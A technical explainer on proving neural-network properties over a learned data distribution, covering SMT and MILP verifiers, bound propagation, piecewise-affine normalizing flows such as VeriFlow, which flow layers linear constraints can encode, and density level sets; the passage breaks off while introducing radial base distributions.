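# Verifying neural networks over a learned data distribution with piecewise-affine flows and linear-arithmetic solvers

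## The problem: proofs about inputs that never occur

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a network meets a stated requirement on every input in a given set. Engineers usually test a trained network instead, by counting its mistakes on a few thousand held-out examples, but this only establishes how the network behaves on those examples. A proof covers infinitely many inputs, including ones that nobody has collected.

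Covering every possible input is also a drawback. Almost all possible inputs to a network that reads images look like television static, and when a requirement fails, the program checking it often returns one of these as the counterexample. One remedy is to learn from data which inputs are likely and prove the requirement only for those. This can be learned with a flow, an invertible neural network that gives each input a probability density. If the flow has a suitable form, the solvers that handle the original network can handle the flow as well.

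### What a verifier decides

A verification query has three parts: the network under test f, a precondition φ that defines a set of inputs, and a postcondition ψ that the outputs must satisfy. The property holds if φ(x) implies ψ(f(x)) for every x. A verifier is a program that tries to prove the property or find a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies φ but whose output violates ψ. A complete verifier always does one or the other if given enough time, while an incomplete verifier may also answer "unknown".

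A neural network that classifies images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, takes a 28 × 28 greyscale image as input, represented as 784 numbers between 0 and 1. It computes ten scores, one per digit, and answers with the highest-scoring digit. We might require that whenever the answer is 7, the confidence exceeds some threshold, where confidence measures how far the score for 7 is above the others. This requirement is the postcondition, and the precondition admits every image.

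No program can try every image one at a time, so solvers search for a counterexample, an input x for which φ(x) is true and ψ(f(x)) is false. They treat the pixels, the value of every neuron and the ten scores as unknowns, write down the conditions a counterexample must meet, and try to solve them. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the property is proved. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same convention in the field's annual contest, where each specification file defines the counterexamples directly and "unsatisfiable" means "proved".

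A verifier must search exhaustively to establish that no counterexample exists. A method that needs less computation follows the network's gradient towards inputs that come closer to breaking the property. But *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (Qin, Dvijotham et al., 2019) points out that such a search can miss the worst input, so its failure to find a counterexample doesn't prove that the property holds. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is much harder to check. When tools disagree, the contest's organisers therefore put the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation.

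### Why linear solvers can handle a neural network

In most networks that verifiers handle, the only non-linear part is the ReLU, a function that returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. The other operations are affine, meaning they compute weighted sums plus constants. If we fix which ReLUs have positive inputs, the whole network becomes a single affine map. The inputs that share one such pattern form a region with flat faces, and n ReLUs allow at most 2ⁿ patterns. The network is therefore piecewise affine, with one affine map on each of finitely many regions.

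For example, a network with one input and two ReLUs can compute y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1). When x is below 0, both ReLUs are off and y = 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first is on and y = x. Above 1, both are on and y = 2 − x. Formulas of linear arithmetic, which join linear equations and inequalities over the real numbers using "and", "or" and "not", can describe this function exactly, but they cannot exactly describe a network that uses smooth curves such as the sigmoid.

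An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a formula of this kind has a solution by combining a logical search over the "or" choices, here the on-off states, with arithmetic reasoning about the inequalities that follow from each choice. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) describes two early solvers, Planet and Reluplex. Planet assigns states to the ReLUs one at a time and drops a partial assignment as soon as its inequalities contradict each other. Reluplex keeps a trial value for every unknown, repairs the constraints that those values break, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only if it has had to repair that ReLU too often. In the worst case, either method goes through all the on-off patterns. The problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network.

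Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) treats the same problem as optimisation. Each ReLU gets a variable that must be 0 or 1, and everything else is a linear constraint. Mature commercial solvers first let these variables take fractional values, which leaves an ordinary linear program, and then force them to whole numbers where necessary. The method needs bounds on each neuron's value in advance, and its speed depends heavily on how tight those bounds are.

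Bound propagation supplies the ranges by pushing an interval, or a pair of linear bounds, through the network layer by layer to enclose every possible output. In the small network above, let x run from 0 to 2. The first ReLU then lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts y between −2 and 2. The true range is 0 to 1. The interval bounds are loose because they treat the two neurons as independent, although both depend on x. A verifier could use these bounds to prove that y never exceeds 2, but it would have to answer "unknown" if asked whether y ever exceeds 1.5. Splitting the input range at x = 1 fixes this because each ReLU then stays either active or inactive throughout each half, and linear bounds give exactly 0 to 1.

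This repeated cutting is called branch and bound, and Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and Planet are special cases of it. The strongest current tools mix the methods. α,β-CROWN, which placed first of thirteen in the 2026 contest, runs bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors and adds a MILP formulation for smaller networks. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, has the architecture of an SMT solver.

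### Too narrow or too wide

All of these methods take the precondition as given, and users have mostly chosen between two kinds. A local property concerns inputs near one known input. The usual example is local robustness, which requires that every image whose pixels each differ from those of a given test image x* by at most a small radius ε gets the same label as x*. A global property, such as the confidence query, concerns all inputs. Fairness is also global when it means that two applicants who differ only in a sensitive attribute must get the same decision.

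Local proofs have the same weakness as testing, because they depend on a finite list of images. With ε = 0.1, the box around one MNIST image fills at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴ of the space of all images, or about one part in 10⁵⁴⁸. Proofs for all 10,000 test images would cover at most about one part in 10⁵⁴⁴. Volume exaggerates the gap, since most possible images look like static, but there are also plausible digits outside every box. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Fijalkow and Gupta (2019) trained three classifiers of different sizes that were all about 99.8% accurate on the MNIST test set, but only about 93% accurate on images from a generative network trained on rotated, sheared and shifted digits. Flaws in the generated images may explain part of the drop. When five people judged 100 generated digits in a separate check, four images were judged to be rubbish or were misread.

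Global proofs are the best result available when they succeed, and they are the natural goal for some networks, such as controllers in the 2026 contest whose inputs are two to six physical quantities and whose safety conditions must hold throughout a bounded state space. For MNIST image classifiers, however, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, ran an unrestricted confidence query and found no counterexample that looked close to the original data. In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) also got noise from an unrestricted search for the digits 7 and 8, but got digit-like images when a flow restricted the search.

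If confidence means the lead over the runner-up, the unrestricted query is bound to fail, because every classifier that ever gives an answer other than 7 violates the property. Gradually changing an image labelled 7 into one labelled 1, with all pixels changing in proportion, changes the scores continuously, so at some point 7 loses the lead. Just before that point, the classifier still answers 7, but by a margin close to zero. A user wants to know whether such undecided images occur among the inputs that the network will receive, so the precondition has to be something like "x is a likely image", which no one can write by hand in terms of pixels.

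### Flows, and the density they assign

A flow learns it from examples. It is an invertible network F that turns a simple random vector z, drawn from a base distribution such as the Gaussian, into a data-like vector x = F(z) of the same length. The space of the vectors z is the latent space, and the distribution of F(z) is the learned distribution, which training brings close to that of the data. To produce a new image, draw z and compute F(z). To find out how likely a given image x is, run the network backwards to z = F⁻¹(x) and apply the change-of-variables formula:

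p(x) = p_B(F⁻¹(x)) · |det ∂F⁻¹/∂x|

Here p_B is the density of the base distribution. The second factor, the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant of F⁻¹, is the rate at which F⁻¹ scales volume near x. (Much of the literature on "normalizing flows" writes F in the other direction, from data to latent space.)

In one dimension the determinant is a slope. Let z follow the standard Gaussian and let F(z) = 2z + 3. The point x = 5 comes from z = 1, where the Gaussian density is 0.242. F⁻¹ has slope 1/2, so p(5) = 0.242 × 1/2 = 0.121. The density halves because F spreads the probability between z = 1 and z = 1.1 over twice the length, from x = 5 to x = 5.2.

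The textbook version of the formula requires F and its inverse to be differentiable everywhere, but a flow built from ReLUs is not differentiable at its kinks. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, AAAI 2026) states that the formula holds for any piecewise affine bijection if it is applied region by region. The proof, which the 2024 version gives in full, splits the base distribution according to the region in which z falls. F is affine within each region, so the ordinary formula holds there. The density of x is the sum of the regions' results, each weighted by the region's probability. Since F is invertible, only one z maps to x, so only one term of the sum is nonzero. The borders between regions have no volume, so z lands on them with probability zero, and the value of the density there affects no probability.

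Suppose the flow in the one-dimensional example instead has a different slope on each side of zero, with F(z) = 2z for z ≥ 0 and F(z) = z/2 for z < 0. The slope jumps at x = 0, but that single point has zero probability. The point x = 2 comes from z = 1 and has density 0.242 × 1/2 = 0.121. The point x = −0.5 comes from z = −1 and has density 0.242 × 2 = 0.484. The two latent points have the same density, but the densities of the corresponding data points differ by a factor of four. This makes it harder to infer likelihood from the latent space, which matters when choosing a flow.

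### From generators to flows

In 2019, before flows were used for this purpose, Fijalkow and Gupta proposed using a generative model as a specification. They used generative adversarial networks (GANs), whose generators turn random noise into images. They fed the generator's output into the classifier and called the classifier robust if, for all but a small share δ of noise vectors, every nearby noise vector also gives a correctly classified image. Checking this required tens of thousands of local robustness proofs, each taking up to a few minutes, so in practice they estimated accuracy by sampling and searched for failures.

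Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, obtained real proofs by keeping the generator small. It produced 8 × 16-pixel runway images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two latent variables. They connected it to a taxiing controller and proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for every image the generator can produce. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, extended the method to generators that end in a sigmoid, as most image generators do, and conceded that the guarantee is only as good as the generator. Also in 2022, Xie and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, and counted an image as in-distribution if its reconstruction error was small. Such combinations are now routine enough that the 2026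 contest includes several, one of them built on the runway generator.

These models lack a usable link between probability and typicality. A ball in a GAN's latent space has a known probability, but the images generated from it are not necessarily the most typical ones, and without an inverse there is no direct way to find the latent point for a real image. An autoencoder's error threshold doesn't correspond to a probability. The 2024 and 2026 versions of *VeriFlow* use a flow instead. With the right kind of flow, a user can ask for a proof over, say, the most likely 90% of inputs, where the 90% is a probability under the learned distribution.

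The job then runs in this order:

1. Choose a flow that linear constraints can express exactly and that keeps likely latent points matched to likely data points.
2. Pick a probability and turn it into linear constraints on z.
3. Write the flow and the network under test as one system of constraints, with the output of the flow as the input of the network.
4. Add the negated postcondition, run the verifier, and pass any counterexample z through F to see it as an image.
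5. Check the flow against held-out data, to learn whether the set covered by the query contains the real inputs it should and how much else it contains.
6. Judge the cost, which grows with both networks and with the size of the set, and decide whether an exact answer is within reach.

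## Choosing a flow that linear constraints can express

A linear-arithmetic solver can represent a flow exactly if every operation between z and x is piecewise affine. Most popular flows don't meet this condition, because their designers wanted accurate densities and fast sampling, and neither requires linear constraints. But a flow is a chain of simple invertible layers, so a user can build one from piecewise-affine layers. The layers' Jacobian determinants also matter. If the determinant of the whole flow is constant, likely latent points map to likely data points, and the next step depends on this.

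In the formulas below, each layer maps an input vector u to an output vector v. The first layer's input is z, and the last layer's output is x.

### Why checking each layer is enough

A chain of piecewise affine layers is itself piecewise affine. Suppose a layer G equals Aᵢu + aᵢ on a region Pᵢ, and the next layer H equals Bⱼv + bⱼ on a region Qⱼ, where each region is the set of points that satisfy some list of linear inequalities. Take the points of Pᵢ that G sends into Qⱼ. On these points,

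H(G(u)) = Bⱼ(Aᵢu + aᵢ) + bⱼ = (BⱼAᵢ)u + (Bⱼaᵢ + bⱼ),

which is affine. Substituting Aᵢu + aᵢ into the inequalities for Qⱼ gives linear inequalities in u, so these points again form a region with flat faces. If G has p regions and H has q, there are at most p·q combinations. Repeating the argument covers a chain of any length.

The inverse of a continuous, invertible, piecewise affine layer is also piecewise affine. On any region Pᵢ with positive volume, the matrix Aᵢ is invertible, because otherwise it would send some nonzero vector to zero, and two points of Pᵢ that differ by a multiple of that vector would have the same output. The inverse on the image of Pᵢ is therefore u = Aᵢ⁻¹(v − aᵢ), and substituting this into the inequalities for Pᵢ shows that the image also has flat faces. Because G is one-to-one and onto, the images fill the output space and meet only at their borders, where neighbouring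 formulas agree.

The flow's training direction makes no difference to the solver, because the constraints for x = F(z) relate z and x in the same way whether the solver starts from z or from x.

### Layers that pass

The standard building block is the additive coupling layer. It splits its input into two parts, leaves u₁ unchanged, and shifts u₂ by an amount that an ordinary network m, the conditioner, computes from u₁:

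v₁ = u₁, v₂ = u₂ + m(u₁)

The inverse of the layer is u₁ = v₁, u₂ = v₂ − m(v₁). It only evaluates the conditioner m forwards, so m need not be invertible and can be any ReLU network. The Jacobian has the blocks (I, 0) in its top row and (∂m/∂u₁, I) in its bottom row. It is triangular with ones on the diagonal, so its determinant is 1 for any m.

With two coordinates and m(u₁) = ReLU(u₁), the layer maps (2, 1) to (2, 3) and leaves (−2, 1) unchanged. It has two affine regions, one on each side of u₁ = 0. Where u₁ > 0, it shifts points up by u₁, which changes shapes but preserves area. A single layer of this kind never changes u₁, so a flow needs several layers that change different coordinates in turn.

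The table compares this layer with the other common ones. The 2024 version of *VeriFlow*, by Abu Zaid and colleagues, surveys most of the layers that pass. In the table, σ is the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant α and leaves positive ones unchanged.

| Layer | Formula | Inverse | Jacobian determinant | Linear constraints? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive coupling | v₁ = u₁, v₂ = u₂ + m(u₁) | u₂ = v₂ − m(v₁) | 1 | Yes, if m is piecewise affine |
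| Additive autoregression | vᵢ = uᵢ + cᵢ(u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁) | uᵢ = vᵢ − cᵢ(u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁), in order | 1 | Yes, if every cᵢ is piecewise affine |
| Permutation | v = Pu | u = Pᵀv | 1 or −1 | Yes |
| Constant scaling | vᵢ = sᵢuᵢ | uᵢ = vᵢ/sᵢ | Product of the sᵢ | Yes |
| LU-factored affine map | v = Mu + b, with M = LU | u = M⁻¹(v − b) | Product of the diagonal of U | Yes |
| LU layer with leaky ReLU | v = σ(Mu + b) | u = M⁻¹(σ⁻¹(v) − b) | det M · αᵏ, for k negative entries | Yes, but the determinant varies |
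| Affine coupling | v₁ = u₁, v₂ = g(u₁)·u₂ + m(u₁) | u₂ = (v₂ − m(v₁))/g(v₁) | Product of the entries of g(u₁) | No |
| Spline coupling, one segment | v₁ = u₁, v₂ = a(u₁) + s(u₁)·(u₂ − t(u₁)) | u₂ = t(v₁) + (v₂ − a(v₁))/s(v₁) | Product of the slopes s(u₁) | No |
| Sigmoid output | vᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−uᵢ)) | uᵢ = log(vᵢ/(1 − vᵢ)) | Product of the vᵢ(1 − vᵢ) | No |

Masked additive convolutions apply additive coupling to images. A mask of zeros and ones, such as a checkerboard, marks the pixels that stay fixed, and a convolutional network m computes the shifts for the others. The layer maps an input u to v = u + (1 − mask)·m(mask·u). Linear constraints can express the multiplications by the mask because the mask is constant. They can also express the convolutions, since a convolution is a linear map that reuses the same weights across the image.

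Additive autoregression shifts each coordinate by an amount that depends on all the earlier ones, so a single layer can change every coordinate except the first. The survey describes a version in which a recurrent network reads the coordinates one by one. Linear constraints can express this version only if the recurrent cell uses ReLUs instead of the usual sigmoids. It is also awkward for a solver, which needs a separate set of constraints for each step, or 783 copies of the cell for one MNIST image.

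An affine map can mix all coordinates at once. LU factoring writes its matrix M as the product of a lower triangular matrix L with ones on its diagonal and an upper triangular matrix U with no zeros on its diagonal. This keeps M invertible throughout training and makes its determinant easy to compute. It excludes a few invertible matrices, such as an exact swap of two coordinates, but can come arbitrarily close to them. Once training ends, M is constant, so the solver only has to handle weighted sums.

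Affine maps between coupling layers can mix coordinates as well as reorder them. Abu Zaid and colleagues give the example of data whose coordinates are all independent. After any permutation, the two halves of the vector are still independent, so one half gives no information about how to transform the other. An affine map can combine the coordinates so that the halves become correlated. The disadvantage is that a full matrix is large, with 784², or about 615,000, entries for MNIST and 9.4 million for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs.

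An LU layer with a leaky ReLU can be expressed in linear constraints, but its determinant is not constant. The leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by α, so dividing them by α inverts it. An ordinary ReLU has no inverse because it sends every negative number to zero. Each negative entry multiplies the determinant by α, so with α = 0.1 and 784 entries, the scaling of volume can differ between regions by a factor of up to 10⁷⁸⁴. The 2024 version lists "LU layers" among those that keep the determinant constant, which is true only of the affine map without the leaky ReLU.

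### Layers that fail

RealNVP, one of the most widely used flows, is built from affine coupling layers, which scale u₂ by g(u₁) as well as shifting it by m(u₁). Because the scale depends on the input, the layer multiplies two unknowns. Using a ReLU network for g would not make the layer piecewise affine. If g(u₁) = 1 + ReLU(u₁), then for positive u₁ the layer computes u₂ + u₁u₂ + m(u₁). Along the line u₁ = u₂ = t, the first two terms become t + t², which no finite number of affine pieces can reproduce. RealNVP also applies an exponential to keep the scale positive, which adds a second function that is not piecewise affine.

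Standard verifiers did not support affine coupling, so Hanspal and Lomuscio simplified it in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (2023). They replaced the scale with a learned constant vector and the shift with a single fully connected layer. They acknowledge that the result is no more expressive than one fully connected layer. Linear constraints required only the scale to be constant, so a ReLU network could still have computed the shift. That would have given an additive coupling layer followed by constant scaling.

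Spline flows transform each coordinate with a curve made of several segments. A curve with straight segments, fixed breakpoints and fixed slopes is piecewise affine, although its determinant varies between segments. But in a spline coupling layer, a conditioner computes the slopes from u₁, so multiplying a slope by u₂ again creates a product of unknowns. The popular rational-quadratic splines also divide one quadratic by another.

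Preprocessing can also introduce functions that linear constraints cannot express. Pixels lie between 0 and 1, while a flow's output is normally unbounded, so many image flows first apply the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), to each pixel p. The flow must then apply a sigmoid to generate an image, and that sigmoid becomes part of F. Shifting and rescaling the data by constants is harmless. The uniform noise that VeriFlow's training adds to 8-bit pixels to make their values continuous is also harmless, because it is not part of F. Without the sigmoid, F may produce pixels below 0 or above 1, but the user can exclude these with linear inequalities.

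Gating and layer normalisation are harder to notice because they sit inside the conditioner. A gate multiplies one computed signal by the sigmoid of another. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's values, which is a linear step, and then divides by their standard deviation, which makes it nonlinear. Batch normalisation, by contrast, is an affine map after training because it uses stored averages. *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues, 2025) describes conditioners "with layer normalization and gating" in USFlows, an open-source library that builds flows from the same blocks as VeriFlow.

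This was a reasonable choice for that paper, which uses flows to detect anomalies and involves no solver. Additive coupling is invertible and has determinant 1 for any conditioner, so the flow still trains and samples normally and scales volume uniformly. The choice causes a problem only when someone tries to write the flow as linear constraints. On their conference poster for VeriFlow, Abu Zaid and colleagues call F "a MILP-encodable ReLU-network", which is true only if the conditioners are ReLU networks.

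A user should therefore inspect the trained flow after exporting it, to check that every operation is piecewise affine. The usual export format, ONNX, stores a network as a graph of elementary operations. Linear constraints can express additions, convolutions, ReLUs, leaky ReLUs, clipping, maxima and multiplication by stored constants, but not exponentials, logarithms, sigmoids, tanh, softplus or square roots. Each multiplication's inputs also need checking, because multiplying by a stored mask is linear but multiplying two computed signals is not. Abu Zaid and colleagues say their library exports only operations that the verification community's standard supports, but a standard can support operations that are not piecewise affine.

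### How VeriFlow combines the layers

VeriFlow consists of blocks of the form

Bᵢ = Aᵢ⁻¹ ∘ Cᵢ ∘ Aᵢ,

where Aᵢ is an LU-factored affine map and Cᵢ is an additive coupling layer. Each block changes to new coordinates, applies the coupling layer there and changes back. For example, let A(u) = (u₁ + u₂, u₂), and let C add the ReLU of the first coordinate to the second. Starting from (1, 2), A gives (3, 2), C gives (3, 5), and A⁻¹ gives (−2, 5). Both coordinates have changed, although there was only one coupling layer. What stays fixed is their sum, 3.

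The determinants of Aᵢ and Aᵢ⁻¹ cancel and the coupling layer has determinant 1, so every block preserves volume. A flow made only of such blocks could bend the base distribution but never spread it out or compress it overall. The complete flow therefore ends in one more affine map:

F = Aₙ₊₁ ∘ Bₙ ∘ … ∘ B₁

The determinant of Aₙ₊₁ can take any nonzero value, and it is the determinant of the whole flow.

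Abu Zaid and colleagues chose this shape because earlier work on flows had found that it performed better than simply alternating affine maps and coupling layers. The two designs can express essentially the same functions, so the benefit must come from training. Between two neighbouring coupling layers, VeriFlow applies Aᵢ⁻¹ and then Aᵢ₊₁, which together amount to a single affine map. A user can therefore multiply the two matrices before verification and give the solver fewer layers. The maps around each coupling layer can also loosen the bounds that a verifier computes, which affects how much computation verification takes.

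Full matrices would be too large for images, so VeriFlow uses 1 × 1 convolutions, which apply the same small matrix to the channels of every pixel. For a 32 × 32 image with three colour channels, this matrix has 9 entries, while a full matrix would have 9.4 million. The determinant of the whole layer is the small matrix's determinant raised to the number of pixels, so small changes have a large effect. A determinant of 1.01, for example, multiplies volume by 1.01¹⁰²⁴, or about 27,000. In the 2025 paper, Abu Zaid and colleagues add a penalty during training that keeps these determinants from growing too large.

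A greyscale image has only one channel, so the matrix is a single number and mixes nothing. The affine maps can mix the image's pixels only if an earlier step has rearranged neighbouring pixels into separate channels, or if the flow uses full matrices.

### What the restriction costs in accuracy

The 2026 version of *VeriFlow* compares its architecture with MACow, a flow made of masked convolutional coupling layers. Both have a constant determinant in this comparison, and Abu Zaid and colleagues regard MACow as the strongest earlier flow with that property. They are compared on negative log-likelihood, the average of −log p(x) over images. Lower is better, and the values can be negative because a density can exceed 1. VeriFlow scored −2389 to MACow's −1251 on the full MNIST set, −1387 to −848 on Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing), and −4500 to −4216 on CIFAR-10. VeriFlow also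 scored better on each of the ten MNIST digits separately.

VeriFlow's advantage over MACow is about 1.45 per pixel on MNIST but only 0.09 per colour value on CIFAR-10. If the logarithms are natural and pixel values run from 0 to 1, the CIFAR-10 scores correspond to about 5.9 bits per colour value for VeriFlow and 6.0 for MACow. Guessing uniformly would take 8 bits, so neither small flow had learned much about colour photographs.

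It's hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the architecture, because the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the affine maps from other differences between the flows. Both had five coupling blocks, or ten for CIFAR-10, and conditioners with three layers. But VeriFlow trained with a learning rate of 10⁻³ and stopped after three epochs without improvement, while MACow, which was unstable at that setting, used 10⁻⁵ and stopped after ten such epochs. Training stably at 100 times the learning rate is a practical advantage. MACow also used a standard Gaussian base distribution, whereas VeriFlow learned the distribution of its latent norms. On MNIST, if the images entered with a single channel, the 1 × 1 convolutions can't have contributed by mixing pixels.

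In the 2024 version, Abu Zaid and colleagues provide some more direct evidence by varying the architecture and the base distribution in separate tests, using digits shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels and simple two-dimensional data. Adding LU maps to NICE, the original additive coupling flow, significantly improved its likelihoods. Base distributions that depend on the sum of absolute values, such as the Laplace, did better than the Gaussian in most of the tests.

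Neither comparison shows what a user gives up by avoiding affine coupling. In the 2025 paper, Abu Zaid and colleagues tested this by comparing their flow with a version that differs only in using affine instead of additive coupling. They trained both on a mixture of two Gaussians in up to 128 dimensions. They gave the Gaussians different spreads, which should favour affine coupling because it can stretch some areas more than others. The two flows estimated the true likelihoods about equally well, but the affine one became numerically unstable at 128 dimensions.

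They also replaced affine coupling with additive coupling and LU maps in three existing systems that detect defects in photographs of industrial products. They scored the systems by AUC, the probability that a defective item receives a higher anomaly score than a sound one. On the MVTec AD benchmark, CFlow's average image-level AUC rose from 72.5% to 90.8%, and its standard deviation over three runs fell from 12.8 points to 1.1. FastFlow's average stayed at about 91%. Some individual results got worse, including FastFlow's AUC on photographs of candles from a second benchmark, which fell from 96.5% to 84.9%. The flows in these systems model features extracted by a pretrained network, which are easier to model than raw pixels. Additive flows are therefore a workable choice, but Draxler finds in *Architectural Constraints of Normalizing Flows* that volume-preserving flows are "fundamentally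 biased", so users need to check them against data.

### Embedding RealNVP anyway

Some solvers accept products and exponentials, so a user could keep affine coupling and choose a more general solver. Wedemeyer, Cramer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Data-Driven Conditional Flexibility Index* to schedule power plants when wind and solar output is uncertain. They trained a RealNVP flow on past renewable output and looked for the schedule that remains safe over the largest ball in latent space. Like a verifier looking for a counterexample, the solver tests a schedule by searching the ball for a point whose renewable output would overload a power line or leave supply and demand unbalanced.

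They exported the flow to ONNX and turned each operation into a constraint for Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. They selected the two parts of the input by multiplying it by a matrix of zeros and ones. The ReLUs, and the clipping that keeps the scale between 0 and 3, required integer variables, as in MILP. But the scale also passes through a softplus, log(1 + eˣ), and then multiplies another variable, which makes the problem a mixed-integer nonlinear program, a harder class than MILP.

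Wedemeyer and colleagues report the size of the encoding for a toy problem in which the flow learns two crescent shapes in the plane. Each block of the flow contains a network with one hidden layer. The counts below were taken before Gurobi simplifies the problem. "General" constraints are those that contain functions such as a maximum or a softplus.

| Blocks | Hidden units per block | Continuous variables | Integer variables | Linear constraints | General constraints | Quadratic constraints | Average solving time |
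|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 100 | 4 | 55 | 30 | 6 | 0.21 s |
| 3 | 9 | 217 | 6 | 114 | 81 | 9 | 1.48 s |
| 4 | 12 | 334 | 8 | 173 | 132 | 12 | 4.64 s |
| 5 | 15 | 475 | 10 | 244 | 195 | 15 | 18.18 s |

Very little of this encoding is nonlinear. For the flow with three blocks and nine hidden units, Gurobi can rewrite 75 of the 81 general constraints in MILP form, which is why one such problem had 132 integer variables after simplification instead of 6. A linear solver cannot handle the flow because of the other six constraints, which are the softplus operations, and the nine quadratic constraints. An additive flow has no softplus operations and no products of unknowns.

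In early runs, numerical errors sometimes led Gurobi to report a solution as optimal when it was not. A stricter numerical setting stopped this but slowed the solver. The equivalent error in a verifier could hide a counterexample and produce a false proof.

The method also scaled poorly. The main experiment used a model of the German grid with only three nodes and a flow with four blocks of twelve hidden units. With more nodes, the flows became so large that Gurobi could not always finish in a reasonable time. The learned shape also added little. Schedules from the best flow worked in 91% of test cases, compared with 90% for a plain box centred on the same flow's forecast.

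### GAN generators and VAE decoders

A solver can also represent generative models other than flows. A GAN's generator and the decoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) both turn a latent vector into an image, usually with convolutions and ReLUs. A VAE is an autoencoder whose training pushes its latent vectors towards a simple distribution. If all their operations are piecewise affine, the proof about chains of layers also applies to these models, since it doesn't require invertible layers.

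Generators that aren't flows can be easier to verify, because their latent space can be much smaller than the image. The runway generator that Katz and colleagues used produces 128 pixels from four numbers, whereas a flow for the same images would need 128 latent variables.

The small latent space also prevents these models from giving a usable density. Four latent variables can produce only a four-dimensional surface in the 128-dimensional image space, and such a surface has zero volume. A real photograph will almost never lie exactly on it, so a proof covering every image on the surface guarantees nothing about the photograph, even if the photograph is very close to the surface. A flow, by contrast, maps a latent region with positive volume to a set of images that also has positive volume.

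A VAE assigns a density to every image, because it models an image as the decoder's output plus a small amount of noise. But that density is p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz, an integral over every latent vector that could have produced x, which in general no finite set of linear constraints can express.

Wu and colleagues use generators that end in a sigmoid, so they start from an approximation instead of an exact encoding. They consider every version of an image that a VAE can produce from latent vectors within a set distance, such as the same street sign under different amounts of snow. The verifier first replaces the sigmoid curve with a region between straight lines that encloses it. If no counterexample exists under this looser constraint, the property holds for the real network.

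If the solver finds a counterexample, it may be spurious, because the solver can choose values inside the region that the sigmoid never takes. At input 0, the region might allow an output of 0.6, although the sigmoid gives 0.5. The method then tightens the region around that point and tries again. Refining only where a spurious counterexample has appeared keeps the problem small, and Wu and colleagues proved more properties this way than existing verifiers could. A flow that ends in a sigmoid could use the same technique. The proofs would still be valid, but the user would no longer have a single exact encoding that works with any linear solver.

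Hanspal and Lomuscio address a different problem, the computation needed to pass a latent set through a large decoder. They divide the network under test into early layers, which extract features from the image, and later layers, which classify those features. They train a small invertible network that maps the features to a latent space. To check a latent set, the verifier passes the set backwards through the invertible network and then forwards through the classifying layers, bypassing both the decoder and the early layers.

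The test used a classifier of celebrity photographs and 100 queries, each checking whether the classifier's answer stays the same along a line between two latent vectors. With a large decoder in the path, the verifier proved none of the queries, refuted 42 and left 58 undecided after about 800 seconds each. With the shortest version of the new path, it settled all 100, proving 99 in an average of 0.4 seconds each. The two methods use different latent spaces, so the proofs don't cover the same images, but the difference in running time is clear.

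The drawback is that Hanspal and Lomuscio prove statements about features, which are harder to connect to real inputs. When they decoded the counterexamples for the celebrity photographs into images, only 34% were still counterexamples for the full network. A further search starting from each of the others found a genuine counterexample nearby.

In the 2025 paper, Abu Zaid and colleagues compress images with a VAE and train a uniformly scaling flow on the compressed vectors. This restores an exact density with far fewer dimensions, but over the compressed vectors, not over images. The encoder can map an unusual image to a likely vector by discarding whatever made it unusual, so they also check how well the decoder reconstructs the original.

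## Turning a probability into linear constraints

If the flow has a constant Jacobian determinant and a suitable base distribution, the most likely 90% of inputs correspond to a ball around the origin of latent space. Its radius comes from a one-dimensional distribution, and if the base distribution is chosen well, linear inequalities describe the ball exactly.

### What "the most likely 90%" means

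Infinitely many sets contain 90% of a distribution's probability. The usual choice is an upper density level set, which contains every input whose density exceeds some threshold t:

L(t) = {x : p(x) > t}

Raising t shrinks the set, so a user can adjust t until the set has the desired probability q. In the 2026 version of *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid and colleagues call this set UDL(q). The remaining inputs, whose density is t or less, form a lower density level set, or tail.

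No other set with probability q has a smaller volume than UDL(q). If another set A has the same probability, then the parts of A and UDL(q) that lie outside their overlap also have equal probability. The density is above t in UDL(q)'s part and at most t in A's part, so A's part needs at least as much volume. A small set is useful for verification because it leaves less room for counterexamples that are noise.

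Some distributions have no level set with probability exactly q. If the density is constant over a region, every level set contains either all of the region or none of it. A uniform distribution, for example, has only level sets of probability 0 and 1. A level set with probability q always exists if, for every density value, the set of points with that density has probability zero, as with the Gaussian and the Laplace.

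In the robustness discussion of their 2026 text, Abu Zaid and colleagues mistakenly write that the set for q includes a 1 − q share of the dataset. By their own definition, the share is q. The mistake would imply that a proof with q = 0.9 covers only a tenth of the data. On their poster, they correctly write that a q% set covers q% of the dataset. The confusion may come from the threshold t, which is a (1 − q)-quantile, so when q = 0.9, 10% of points have a density below t. The set covers a share q of the real data only as far as the learned distribution matches the true one, which has to be tested separately.

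### Base distributions that depend only on a norm

Finding t directly would require integrating a density over hundreds of dimensions. Radial base distributions avoid this integration. They use one of three common measures of a vector's length. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value. For the vector (3, −4), these norms give 7, 5 and 4, respectively.

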